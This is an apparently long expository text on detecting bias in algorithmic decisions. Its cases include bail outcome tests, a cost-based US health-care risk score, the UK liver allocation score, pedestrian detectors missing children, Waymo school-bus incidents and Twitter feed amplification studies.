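An outcome test uses results only from people who were selected. Nobody observes how a rejected job applicant would have performed, or whether a defendant held in jail would have come to court. Computer scientists call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues. It also notes that medical researchers had long known of a similar problem, where studies can misjudge a diagnostic method's accuracy if only patients who seem ill get the definitive test.

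One response is to predict the missing outcomes from the observed ones. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), such predictions can amplify biases in the available data. For instance, if a bank has approved only exceptional applicants from one group, their repayment record is weak evidence of whether the ordinary applicants it turned down would have repaid.

Random assignment of cases to judges allows a better estimate of misconduct risk. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. In their main specification, they estimated an overall misconduct risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

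With those two figures, they could compare release rates for defendants who would have behaved the same way. White defendants' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants' in the same courts at the same times. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was still at least 4.2 points. It would disappear only if the overall risk for Black defendants were 51.6%, which would mean the extrapolation was badly wrong.

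Outcome tests can't measure this gap, because some of it can arise under a single threshold. A judge who predicts risk accurately and applies the same threshold to everyone would pass the marginal test, but may still detain more of the Black defendants who would have behaved well, because their group's average risk raises the prediction for each of them.

### Applying the tests to AI systems

When software scores people and accepts everyone above a cut-off, an auditor with access to the logs can read each score and the threshold. The auditor can then look directly at people who barely passed, without comparing averages or, as the threshold test does, guessing the shape of the risk curves. The objection from Canay and colleagues is also much weaker here, because no unrecorded sympathy for parents influences the software's decisions. If the score is the software's prediction of the outcome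 and the cut-off is fixed, nothing else affects the decision.

Equal cut-offs still don't guarantee an equal standard. Suppose a lender's software approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 90%. Among borrowers who barely passed, 90% of group A repay and 95% of group B do. The software's predictions are too low for group B, so its members in effect need a 95% chance of repaying to get a loan. Gaebler and Goel treat this as a double standard, even if nobody intended it, because they define the threshold in terms of true risk.

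The two bars again imply trade-off weights. Requiring a 90% chance of repayment means accepting one default for every nine repaid loans, while requiring 95% means accepting one for every 19. The lender therefore acts as if a default by someone in group B were about twice as bad as one by someone in group A. Detecting a difference between 90% and 95% with the usual 80% power takes about 430 borrowers near the cut-off in each group, which a large lender could find quickly.

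Outcomes are still missing for people below the cut-off. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which an analyst can recover what those outcomes would show. Selection must depend only on recorded information, apart from chance, and every kind of person must have some chance of selection. Human decision-makers often break the first condition because, like a judge, they see things that aren't in the file. Software that decides alone from logged inputs meets the first condition, but a fixed cut-off breaks the second because nobody below it gets a loan.

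A uniform model also removes the variation in leniency that the bail studies depend on, because every copy applies the same cut-off. An auditor could use a date when the company lowered the cut-off and look at the people who would have failed the day before, if the scores and the mix of applicants stayed the same. Different employers may also set different cut-offs on the same score, but people choose where to apply, so their applicants aren't comparable as randomly assigned defendants are. The most reliable substitute is for the company to approve a small random share of the people below the cut-off. For loans this would lead to some additional defaults, but for bail it could lead to crimes against people who never agreed to the experiment.

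Researchers have been able to test bail algorithms because human judges still made the decisions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) found that an algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the total gap in its recommendations.

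The follow-up paper *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024; journal version 2025) looked for the source of such gaps in the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, so any algorithm that counts convictions against people will tend to give Black defendants higher risk scores. A conventional algorithm's scores were 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants at equal potential. The researchers subtracted from each input the part that race explained among people with the same potential, and corrected for the missing outcomes. This removed the gap and cut the mean squared prediction error by 12.1%. It is unclear whether a court could legally use the adjusted algorithm, because the adjustment explicitly takes race into account.

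If a court let the algorithm decide every case, it would lose the variation between judges that made these measurements possible. The scores would also depend on the outcome the researchers chose. Arrests partly reflect where police patrol, although the New York judges' results were similar when Arnold and colleagues counted only missed court dates. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than one it shouldn't be predicting. An auditor could run this test before an outcome test, since an algorithm can treat groups equally while predicting the wrong outcome.

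In hiring, a recruiter usually decides whether to hire the people the software recommends. If older employees whom Workday's tools had recommended outperformed younger ones, either the software or the recruiters might have held older applicants to a higher standard. An employer could distinguish these explanations by sending recruiters a random sample of all applicants, without the software's recommendations, and recording how the people they hired performed. Some of those hires would be people the software would have rejected, and their performance would show whether the software's standard was higher for older applicants.

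## When group statistics exposed what a score was optimising

A bail algorithm trained on arrest records predicts arrests, although the court cares about crimes. Developers often have to make such substitutions because their real goal is hard to measure. A *proxy target* is the measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises instead. In two health-care cases, researchers noticed an odd pattern in who got help and traced it largely to a proxy target.

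### A US score for extra care

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospitals and insurers use commercial scores to pick the patients who seem likely to need the most care. By industry estimates in 2019, these scores covered about 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used algorithms for selecting patients for extra care. They had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically flagged patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

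The score put Black patients at a disadvantage, but selection rates did not show it. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients flagged automatically, so they were about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as white patients were. Under the four-fifths rule, the score would have had an adverse impact on white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing how ill people with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This comparison is made at the cut-off, so it avoids the infra-marginality that can mislead an outcome test. Laboratory results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. These results matter because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees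 a doctor.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The widely quoted 46.5% probably overstates what a better score would do, because the simulation replaced white patients only with Black ones, and some white patients below the cut-off must also have been sicker than some of those above it.

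### Tracing the gap to cost

The score might have produced the gap in illness by using race directly, by missing illnesses that were poorly documented in Black patients' records, or by predicting something other than illness. Obermeyer and colleagues could investigate these possibilities because they had the score's inputs and knew its training target, which is rare for outsiders. Race wasn't among the inputs, and the target was each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

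The score predicted spending fairly accurately for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, a difference of about 4%. An auditor who checked the score only against spending would have found little wrong with it.

The health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The Black patients had fewer specialist visits and planned operations, and more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' mistrust of doctors and doctors' bias. A score that predicts spending accurately will therefore rank Black patients below equally ill white patients.

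The most direct evidence came from three new models, which the researchers trained in the same way on the same kind of data but to predict different outcomes. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
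| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the prediction target from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, although nothing else about the models had changed, so the choice of target can produce a large gap on its own. The increase is also a more realistic guide to what retraining could achieve than the 46.5% figure.

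Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected only a little of the gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and confirmed the result. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

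They planned to build such improvements into a later version. Nobody seems to have published what happened to the score in use, so the 84% is a trial result, not a known change in who gets care. The researchers also offered other developers free help, according to *Research Insights*, a summary from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. Other scores probably had the same flaw, since an actuarial comparison of ten leading products had judged them all by how well they predicted cost. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, a later study, notes that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed models for bias.

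### The UK's liver-allocation score

In March 2018, the UK changed how it allocates livers from donors who have died of a brain injury. Previously, it offered most of these livers to a transplant centre near the donor, which chose the patient. Now, when such a liver becomes available, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for most adults on the national waiting list. After considering some urgent and special cases, it offers the liver first to the patient with the highest score. In seven and a half years, surgeons transplanted 2,389 livers through these offers.

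The calculation uses two statistical models, which Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe as predicting survival on the list and survival after a transplant. In simplified form:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without it

Both numbers cover only the next five years, or 1,826 days. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the scheme's aims as more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Days gained within five years are a proxy for the first aim.

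In a hypothetical example, a 30-year-old would live two years without a transplant and 30 years with one. A 65-year-old would live six months without it and 12 years with it. The younger patient would gain 28 years and the older one 11.5. But within the five-year limit, the younger patient gains only three years and the older one 4.5, so the older patient gets the liver.

### How younger patients fared

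Younger patients waited longer even before 2018, as the news site agediscrimination.info pointed out in 2023, so a longer wait alone doesn't show what the score did. The change over time is more informative. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) found that the median age of adults joining the list had stayed between 54 and 56, but the age mix of people receiving the livers covered by the new scheme had changed by more than chance would explain.

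Seven patient organisations raised the issue in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They cite research that calculated what the score would be for patients at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit, using the records of 1,808 people whose disease was severe enough for the waiting list, supplemented with synthetic data. It also notes that livers had moved from younger to older patients since 2018. The table gives the median for each age group.

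| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD, a British measure of how advanced someone's liver disease is, was the same for both groups, as were two foreign measures, but the older group's benefit scores were almost twice as high. Some older patients whose disease was too mild for the waiting list could score high enough to make an offer likely, while many younger ones needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease.

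The five-year limit explains the third row of the table. Younger people usually live far longer after a successful transplant, but the model can't count more than 1,826 days for anyone. The patient organisations say that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data, and that the limit underestimates the benefit to the young.

The limit doesn't explain the second row, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in scores. The model predicts that without a transplant, older patients will die much sooner than younger patients whose livers are equally diseased. This may be true, since older people often have other illnesses. UKELD can't show whether it is, because it measures only liver disease.

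The prediction may also be partly wrong. Nobody observes how long a patient who received a liver would have lived without it, which is the selective labels problem again. If doctors used to transplant the sickest young patients quickly, the young people who stayed on the list would have been healthier, and a model trained on the list would overestimate how long a sick young person could wait. The Scottish researchers also warn that biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions less accurate.

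To confirm why the scores differed, the researchers needed the formula and a separate measure of disease. With these, they could show that the score gave older patients priority over equally ill younger ones. Deciding how much of that priority was a mistake would require reliable evidence about survival without a transplant, which is much harder to get.

### Cancer patients

People with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, had a different problem. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised the score's results and lack of transparency in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The patient organisations cite the letter when they say that the health service adjusted the algorithm to deal with an unintended consequence for these patients. In April 2025, they asked whether the adjustment had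 worked.

The evidence on outcomes is weaker here than for age. The ninety-month review found a statistically significant change in the mix of diseases among people receiving livers from brain-dead donors, but this doesn't show that cancer patients fared worse than their medical need warranted. The share of adults joining the list who had this cancer also fell, from 20% before the scheme to 17% in 2024/25.

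The way the score handles cancer suggests how it could go wrong. A technical paper from NHS Blood and Transplant describes separate baselines for patients with and without cancer. The reference patient with cancer has much better liver blood tests than the one without. The score therefore has to capture much of the added danger from cancer through three variables: the size of the largest tumour, the number of tumours and the level of AFP, a protein that some liver tumours release. If those variables miss part of the danger, the model will overestimate how long cancer patients can wait and score them too low. An error in the cancer baseline would move all cancer patients up or down the list together.

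### The health service's defence

No allocation rule can satisfy everyone when there are too few livers. *Your voice matters* (British Liver Trust, 2025), written to support a review of the allocation scheme, describes three possible goals. Allocating by need would put the sickest patients first, and allocating by utility would favour those likely to live longest after a transplant. The current scheme aims for benefit, the difference a transplant makes. The charity explains that a different person would be offered the liver under each goal.

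The health service had evidence for its choice. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared these three goals with the old system. In the simulation, allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the list and maximised years of life. If older patients do die sooner while waiting, giving them priority helps the scheme save lives. The Scottish research also reports that short-term deaths on the list fell after 2018 and that mortality became more equal across ages.

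The official monitoring figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. These figures cover the pandemic, when the service suspended the scheme for over three months, and several versions of the score. In September 2019, an untested software change affected which patients appeared on the offer lists for eight days. The service updated the model's estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set one factor, whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, to zero.

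The monitoring also omits long-term survival, as the score does. Deaths on the list and survival after one year can show whether the scheme saves lives in the short term, but not whether it sacrifices decades of life among the young to do so.

### The 2025 review

The service reviewed the scheme in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), the charity's response to a late draft, says the review recommended an appeals process and a score based on need, including quality of life and other clinical factors. The review also recommended not using age as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease usually diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. Some patients have described their time on the waiting list as "years lost". The charity was also concerned that the service had left some agreed changes unimplemented for more than five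 years.

Switching to a score based on need, meaning the risk of death without a transplant, would make the five-year limit on how much post-transplant survival counts irrelevant. It wouldn't by itself help younger patients much, because most of their disadvantage comes from the prediction that they will survive longer without a transplant, and the new score would use that prediction too. The recommendation about age is therefore important, but if older patients really are at greater risk, ignoring age completely could lead to more deaths on the waiting list.

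In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who had signed the *Lancet* letter, would help lead its implementation. The service doesn't seem to have announced a start date for a revised score.

### Did the scores value cost and age?

At the 97th percentile, a Black patient with 4.8 chronic conditions got the same score as a white patient with 3.8. The choices at the cut-off are consistent with the American score giving a Black patient's condition about 79% of the weight of a white patient's. They are also consistent with a score that ranked patients by expected spending and gave race no weight. Many sets of weights usually fit the same choices.

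The two descriptions of the score make different predictions, however. Suppose a new clinic makes it easier for Black patients to see specialists. If the score tracks spending, their scores will rise with their bills, even if they are no sicker than before. If it simply discounts illness in Black patients, their scores will not change. The spending description also predicts that scores will be too low for anyone who gets less treatment than they need, whatever their race, such as people who live far from a hospital. It is the better account of the system's effective values because it explains the gap and predicts where else to look for one. The 79% is still a useful measure of the harm under the spending patterns of the time.

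The liver score counts the days of life a transplant would add in the next five years and gives no weight to any later ones. "The liver score valued age" is a weaker description because it correctly predicts that older patients will usually rank higher but gets individual cases wrong. An older patient who is predicted to live for years without a transplant gets a low score, while a younger one close to death gets a high score.

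Changing the time limit would help distinguish these descriptions. With a ten-year limit, the 65-year-old in the hypothetical example would still come first, gaining 9.5 years to the 30-year-old's eight. With a 15-year limit, the 30-year-old would come first, by 13 years to 11.5. A fixed preference for older people wouldn't reverse when only the time limit changed.

Neither description is a claim about what the designers wanted. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health needs and is available in many data sets. Saving money was also one of the programme's goals, so cost was partly a legitimate target. The liver score's designers openly aimed to add years of life, and used a five-year limit because of the data they had. In both cases the priority came from a reasonable-looking choice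 of what to measure, and asking the designers about their intentions would probably not have revealed it.

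## Telling low priority from low ability

If a fleet injures more children than adults in the same number of encounters, it might give a child's injury less weight, detect children later, or meet them in harder conditions, such as when they run out from between parked cars. Better exposure data could rule out the last explanation. Low priority and low ability are harder to tell apart, because either one makes the fleet act as if it gave children less weight.

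The right fix depends on whether the problem is low ability or low priority. Better cameras would help a fleet that can't detect children, but not one that detects them and drives on.

### Two cars that brake alike

Suppose two self-driving cars, A and B, each multiply the estimated chance of hitting a pedestrian by the weight they give the injury. They brake when the result exceeds 1 point, which is the weight they give to the delay and the risk of a rear-end crash. Both cars give an adult's injury 100 points and estimate the risk to adults correctly, so they brake when the chance of hitting an adult exceeds 1%.

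Car A also gives a child's injury 100 points, but its software puts the chance of hitting a child at half the true value. Car B estimates that chance correctly but gives a child's injury only 50 points.

| | Weight on a child's injury | Estimated chance when the true chance is 2% | Weight × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Car B | 50 | 2% | 1 |

Both cars brake for a child only when the true chance passes 2%. They would do this on every street and in all weather, so they would injure the same people. The weight formula, applied to the real risks, gives a child's injury half the weight of an adult's for both cars, but it can't show that only car B's programmers chose that ratio.

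Driving in more cities wouldn't help either. An auditor can infer a planner's weights from how it drives on varied streets if the planner estimates the risks correctly, but here the auditor doesn't know whether it does.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. The paper is about machines that try to learn what people want by observing them, but the proof applies to any decision-maker. It starts from a policy π and a reward function R, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and adds a planner p that turns the reward function into the policy. The planner contains all the decision-maker's skill, mistakes and biases.

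A planner p and a reward function R explain a policy π if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some such planner exists, because a planner could ignore its reward function and always produce π. An auditor can therefore reconcile any behaviour with any goal by assuming the right kind of incompetence. More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the auditor knows the whole policy.

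A scientist would normally choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-and-goal pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that some absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible. One is a car with no goals whose planner produces the policy π. Another is a car whose only goal is to do exactly what it does. A program that describes the policy needs only a few extra lines to describe either pair, and no explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because every explanation has to generate it.

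Choosing the simplest description that fits a car's behavior doesn't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose car C has car B's weights with the signs reversed, so that it counts injuries as good, but its planner always picks the option with the worst score. Car C drives exactly like car B, and its description is longer by little more than two minus signs.

The simplicity result is less conclusive than the theorem. It depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue only informally that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and they base this on how hard human biases are to specify. Engineers often build a car's detection and planning software as separate parts, so an auditor with access to those parts has evidence that nobody has about a human mind.

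People infer goals from behaviour all the time and often agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this takes assumptions that can't come from the behaviour itself. For a car, a reasonable assumption is that the planner tries to avoid collisions and treats the detector's output as its best estimate of where people are. This excludes car C, but distinguishing A from B also requires measuring how well the detector works.

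### Pedestrian detectors by age and skin tone

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in an image. Researchers usually count a person as detected if the area shared by this box and one drawn by a human is at least 50% of the total area the two boxes cover. The *miss rate* is the share of people the detector fails to find.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that leading detectors performed clearly worse on children than on adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 street images from four data sets, in which annotators had labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children.

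| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 1.8 |

None of these detectors decides whether to brake, so the gap can't come from giving some people's injuries less weight. A planner that weighted every injury equally but relied on one of these detectors alone would still brake less often for children.

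The gap didn't close as detection got better. The detectors that missed the fewest adults had the largest ratios, and the difference was also larger for Cascade RCNN (21 percentage points) than for CSP (13). At night, the average miss rate rose to 38% for adults and 63% for children.

Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they look smaller. The boxes around children were smaller than those around adults, and people the detectors missed also had smaller boxes. But the study didn't compare children and adults whose boxes were the same size, so it is unclear how much of the gap size explains. Even if size explained all of it, children would still be at a disadvantage. A child 1.1 metres tall at a distance of 19 metres looks about as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 30 metres. A detector that treats the two images identically will detect the child 11 metres later than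 the adult, which is about 0.8 seconds of driving at 30 miles per hour.

The evidence of a gap by skin tone has weakened. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, scored eight detectors on average precision, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are wrong. When a box had to overlap by 75% to count, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for darker-skinned ones. Excluding partly hidden people didn't remove the difference. But at the usual 50% overlap, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The detectors seem to have found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less exactly around darker-skinned people. The test also included only 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming even a five-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and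 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians.

King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), which announced an earlier version of the study by Li and colleagues, said that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. The revised paper reports an average difference in miss rates of 0.44 percentage points, with light-skinned people missed slightly more often. Three of the eight detectors had a significant gap, and all three missed more light-skinned people. This result is based on 3,513 people and agrees with what Wilson and colleagues had found at 50% overlap. The age gap was about 20 points in both versions.

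In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) later looked for features of the scene that could explain such gaps, using about 195,000 images of pedestrians from 31 European cities. Detectors more often missed people whose legs were together, whose arms were straight or who were seen from the side, and hidden legs caused more misses than a hidden head. A group that crosses the road more often is seen from the side more often, so it could have a higher miss rate for reasons unrelated to age or skin tone. For these features, unlike age, the detector with the lowest overall miss rate (Cascade R-CNN again) also had the smallest gaps.

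### From miss rates to crash rates

These tests use single photographs, so their miss rates don't measure how often a robotaxi fails to see a child. A car records many images a second as it approaches, and Waymo's cars also have lasers and radar. If a detector missed a child in 26% of images, and each miss were independent, it would miss the same child in ten images in a row about once in 700,000 times. But real misses aren't independent, because a child behind a parked van is hidden in all ten. The crash rate depends mostly on these persistent failures, which an average over photographs measures poorly.

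The detectors are also research programs. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, told King's College London that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems and so almost certainly have the same problem. That is plausible, but carmakers don't release the details needed to confirm it.

Outcomes also depend on the planner, which can make up for a weak detector by slowing down near schools, or cancel the benefit of a good one by driving too fast to stop. The crash record isn't yet enough to resolve the question, because Waymo's seven injury crashes with pedestrians are too few to divide by age.

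### Ways to separate the explanations

A single collision rarely shows whether the cause was low priority or low ability. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a student, who had minor injuries, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The braking suggests that the software had detected an obstacle, but it doesn't show how early, or whether the car would have slowed down sooner for an adult.

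Testers could replay such an encounter in a simulator, replacing the child with an adult who follows the same path at the same speed. If the car brakes earlier for the adult, the street and the traffic can't be the reason. This test wouldn't distinguish car A from car B, because both brake later for children. To tell them apart, the testers could bypass the detector and the risk estimate, and give the planner the true chance of a collision. Car A would then brake for a child at 1%, as it does for an adult, while car B would still brake only at 2%.

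The replay is only as good as the simulated images, and it leaves out differences in how children and adults move. Bypassing the detector also works only if the software has a separate detector. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may have nowhere to insert the correct probability.

An auditor without a simulator could compare *matched encounters* from the fleet's logs, pairing each child with an adult at the same distance, speed and time of day. Matching can remove only the differences that the logs record, and it can hide a real problem if the pairs are chosen too narrowly. In tests by Li and colleagues, detectors missed men and women equally often by day but missed women more often at night (36.6% against 33.2% for men), so an auditor who compared only daytime pairs would not have found the gap.

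Changing the risk of braking while keeping the car's view of the person the same can show whether the car detected the person. Suppose a fleet fails to brake for 40 of 1,000 children when a van is close behind. Braking is less risky without the van, so if the software had detected the children but given them little weight, it should brake for more of them. If the number stays at 40, the software probably never detected them. This check can identify complete misses, but it can't distinguish car A from car B, because halving an estimate has the same effect as halving a weight, however risky braking is.

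The company can also improve only the detector and check whether the gap closes. It would close for car A, which would treat children and adults alike if its estimates were correct, but it would remain for car B, which has no errors to correct.

But a change that narrows a gap in outcomes doesn't necessarily reverse what caused it. *VLM-VPI* (2026) describes a simulated car with an adjustable safety factor for each age group. A higher factor makes the car react earlier. With the factor at 1.0 for everyone, the car had ten near-collisions with children, 11 with older people and two with other adults. Raising the factor for children to 1.4 cut near-collisions with them to four. Someone who saw only this improvement might conclude that the car had previously undervalued children, although it had used the same factor for all three groups.

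### Weaknesses the developer knows about

A detector's ability depends partly on what its developers decided to prioritise. Most detectors give each box a confidence score for containing a person, and developers choose the minimum score at which the car reacts. In the tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when every box counted and 61% when the minimum score was 0.75. A lower minimum makes the car brake more often for things that aren't people, so developers have to weigh pedestrians' safety against comfort and the risk of rear-end crashes.

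Developers face a similar choice in training, where software learns by reducing its total error over many examples, usually weighted equally. Wilson and colleagues' images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned pedestrians, so that group could have up to 3.5 times as much influence on the result. When the researchers tripled the weight on darker-skinned pedestrians, the score at 75% overlap rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for that group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned pedestrians. The gap barely narrowed, and the test set was small. Still, as with the employer who could score a test differently, a developer who turns down an easy fix reveals more about its priorities than one who turns down a difficult fix.

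Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it is to tell low priority from low ability. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses in the school year that began in 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company had found a software fault and issued an update on 17 November. Waymo said its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, and refused the Texas authorities' request to suspend service. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes further cases in January.

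In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company should stop operating because of a known fault. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads only while school buses were running, and Koopman notes that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars. Either measure would have cost much less than a full shutdown, so refusing them is stronger evidence of Waymo's priorities than refusing a shutdown would be.

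But the company's decision also fits more than one combination of goals and beliefs. Waymo may have given the added risk to children little weight compared with a few hours of service, or it may have given that risk great weight but wrongly believed that the update had worked. It could also argue that human drivers would have replaced its cars and injured more people. Its internal test results from November would help separate these explanations, because if they showed that the fault remained, a mistaken belief would no longer excuse the decision.

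### Randomised experiments on social media feeds

Social media companies can rule out harder conditions as an explanation by giving a random group of users a feed without a ranking algorithm. Any difference between their feeds and other users' feeds, beyond chance, is then due to the algorithm.

Twitter, now called X, began to rank posts with machine learning in 2016. It kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed with the newest first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users whose feeds were ranked. They looked at posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Their measure was:

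amplification = (reach in ranked feeds / reach in chronological feeds) − 1

Reach is the number of people who saw at least one of the posts, adjusted for the sizes of the two groups. An amplification of 100% means ranking doubled the audience.

In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. Amplification was 167% for Canada's Conservatives and 43% for its Liberals, and 176% for Britain's Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Germany was the only country where the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm didn't generally favour the far left or far right over moderate parties.

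When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true, because each reader counts only once toward a party's reach. Suppose each party has two politicians, and ranking doubles each politician's audience from 100 people to 200. In chronological feeds, a party's two politicians reach different people, so each party reaches 200. If ranking shows both of one party's politicians to the same 200 people, that party still reaches 200 and its amplification is zero. If the other party's politicians each reach a different 200, that party reaches 400 and its amplification is 100%.

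Huszár and colleagues did not establish the cause. One possibility is that parties use Twitter differently and the algorithm promotes a certain style of posting. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Users with chronological feeds still saw posts that others had shared because of the algorithm, which probably reduced the measured difference between the two groups.

#### What users say they want

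*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Twitter's algorithm was giving people what they wanted. As of April 2023, the algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a post for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten posts from the ranked and the chronological feeds of 806 American users. They mixed each user's posts together and asked the user about them.

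Compared with posts in the chronological feed, the ranked posts expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24). Users liked the ranked posts slightly better overall (0.06) but liked the political ones less (−0.18). So the algorithm predicted engagement well but, for politics, did badly at finding what people said they valued.

The same feed can be read as a sign of low priority or low ability, depending on the algorithm's goal. If the goal was engagement, the algorithm was competent and gave users' stated wishes little weight. If the goal was to satisfy users, it used a poor measure, much as the American health-care score did by using cost.

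The researchers then built a third feed from the roughly 20 posts each user had rated, choosing the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, which suggests that the ranking target mattered. But it contained fewer posts from the other political side, and about as much hostility towards that side as the engagement feed, so some of the engagement feed's bias matched what users deliberately chose. Because the third feed drew on so few posts, the experiment can't show what a whole platform run this way would look like.

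#### Newer experiments on X

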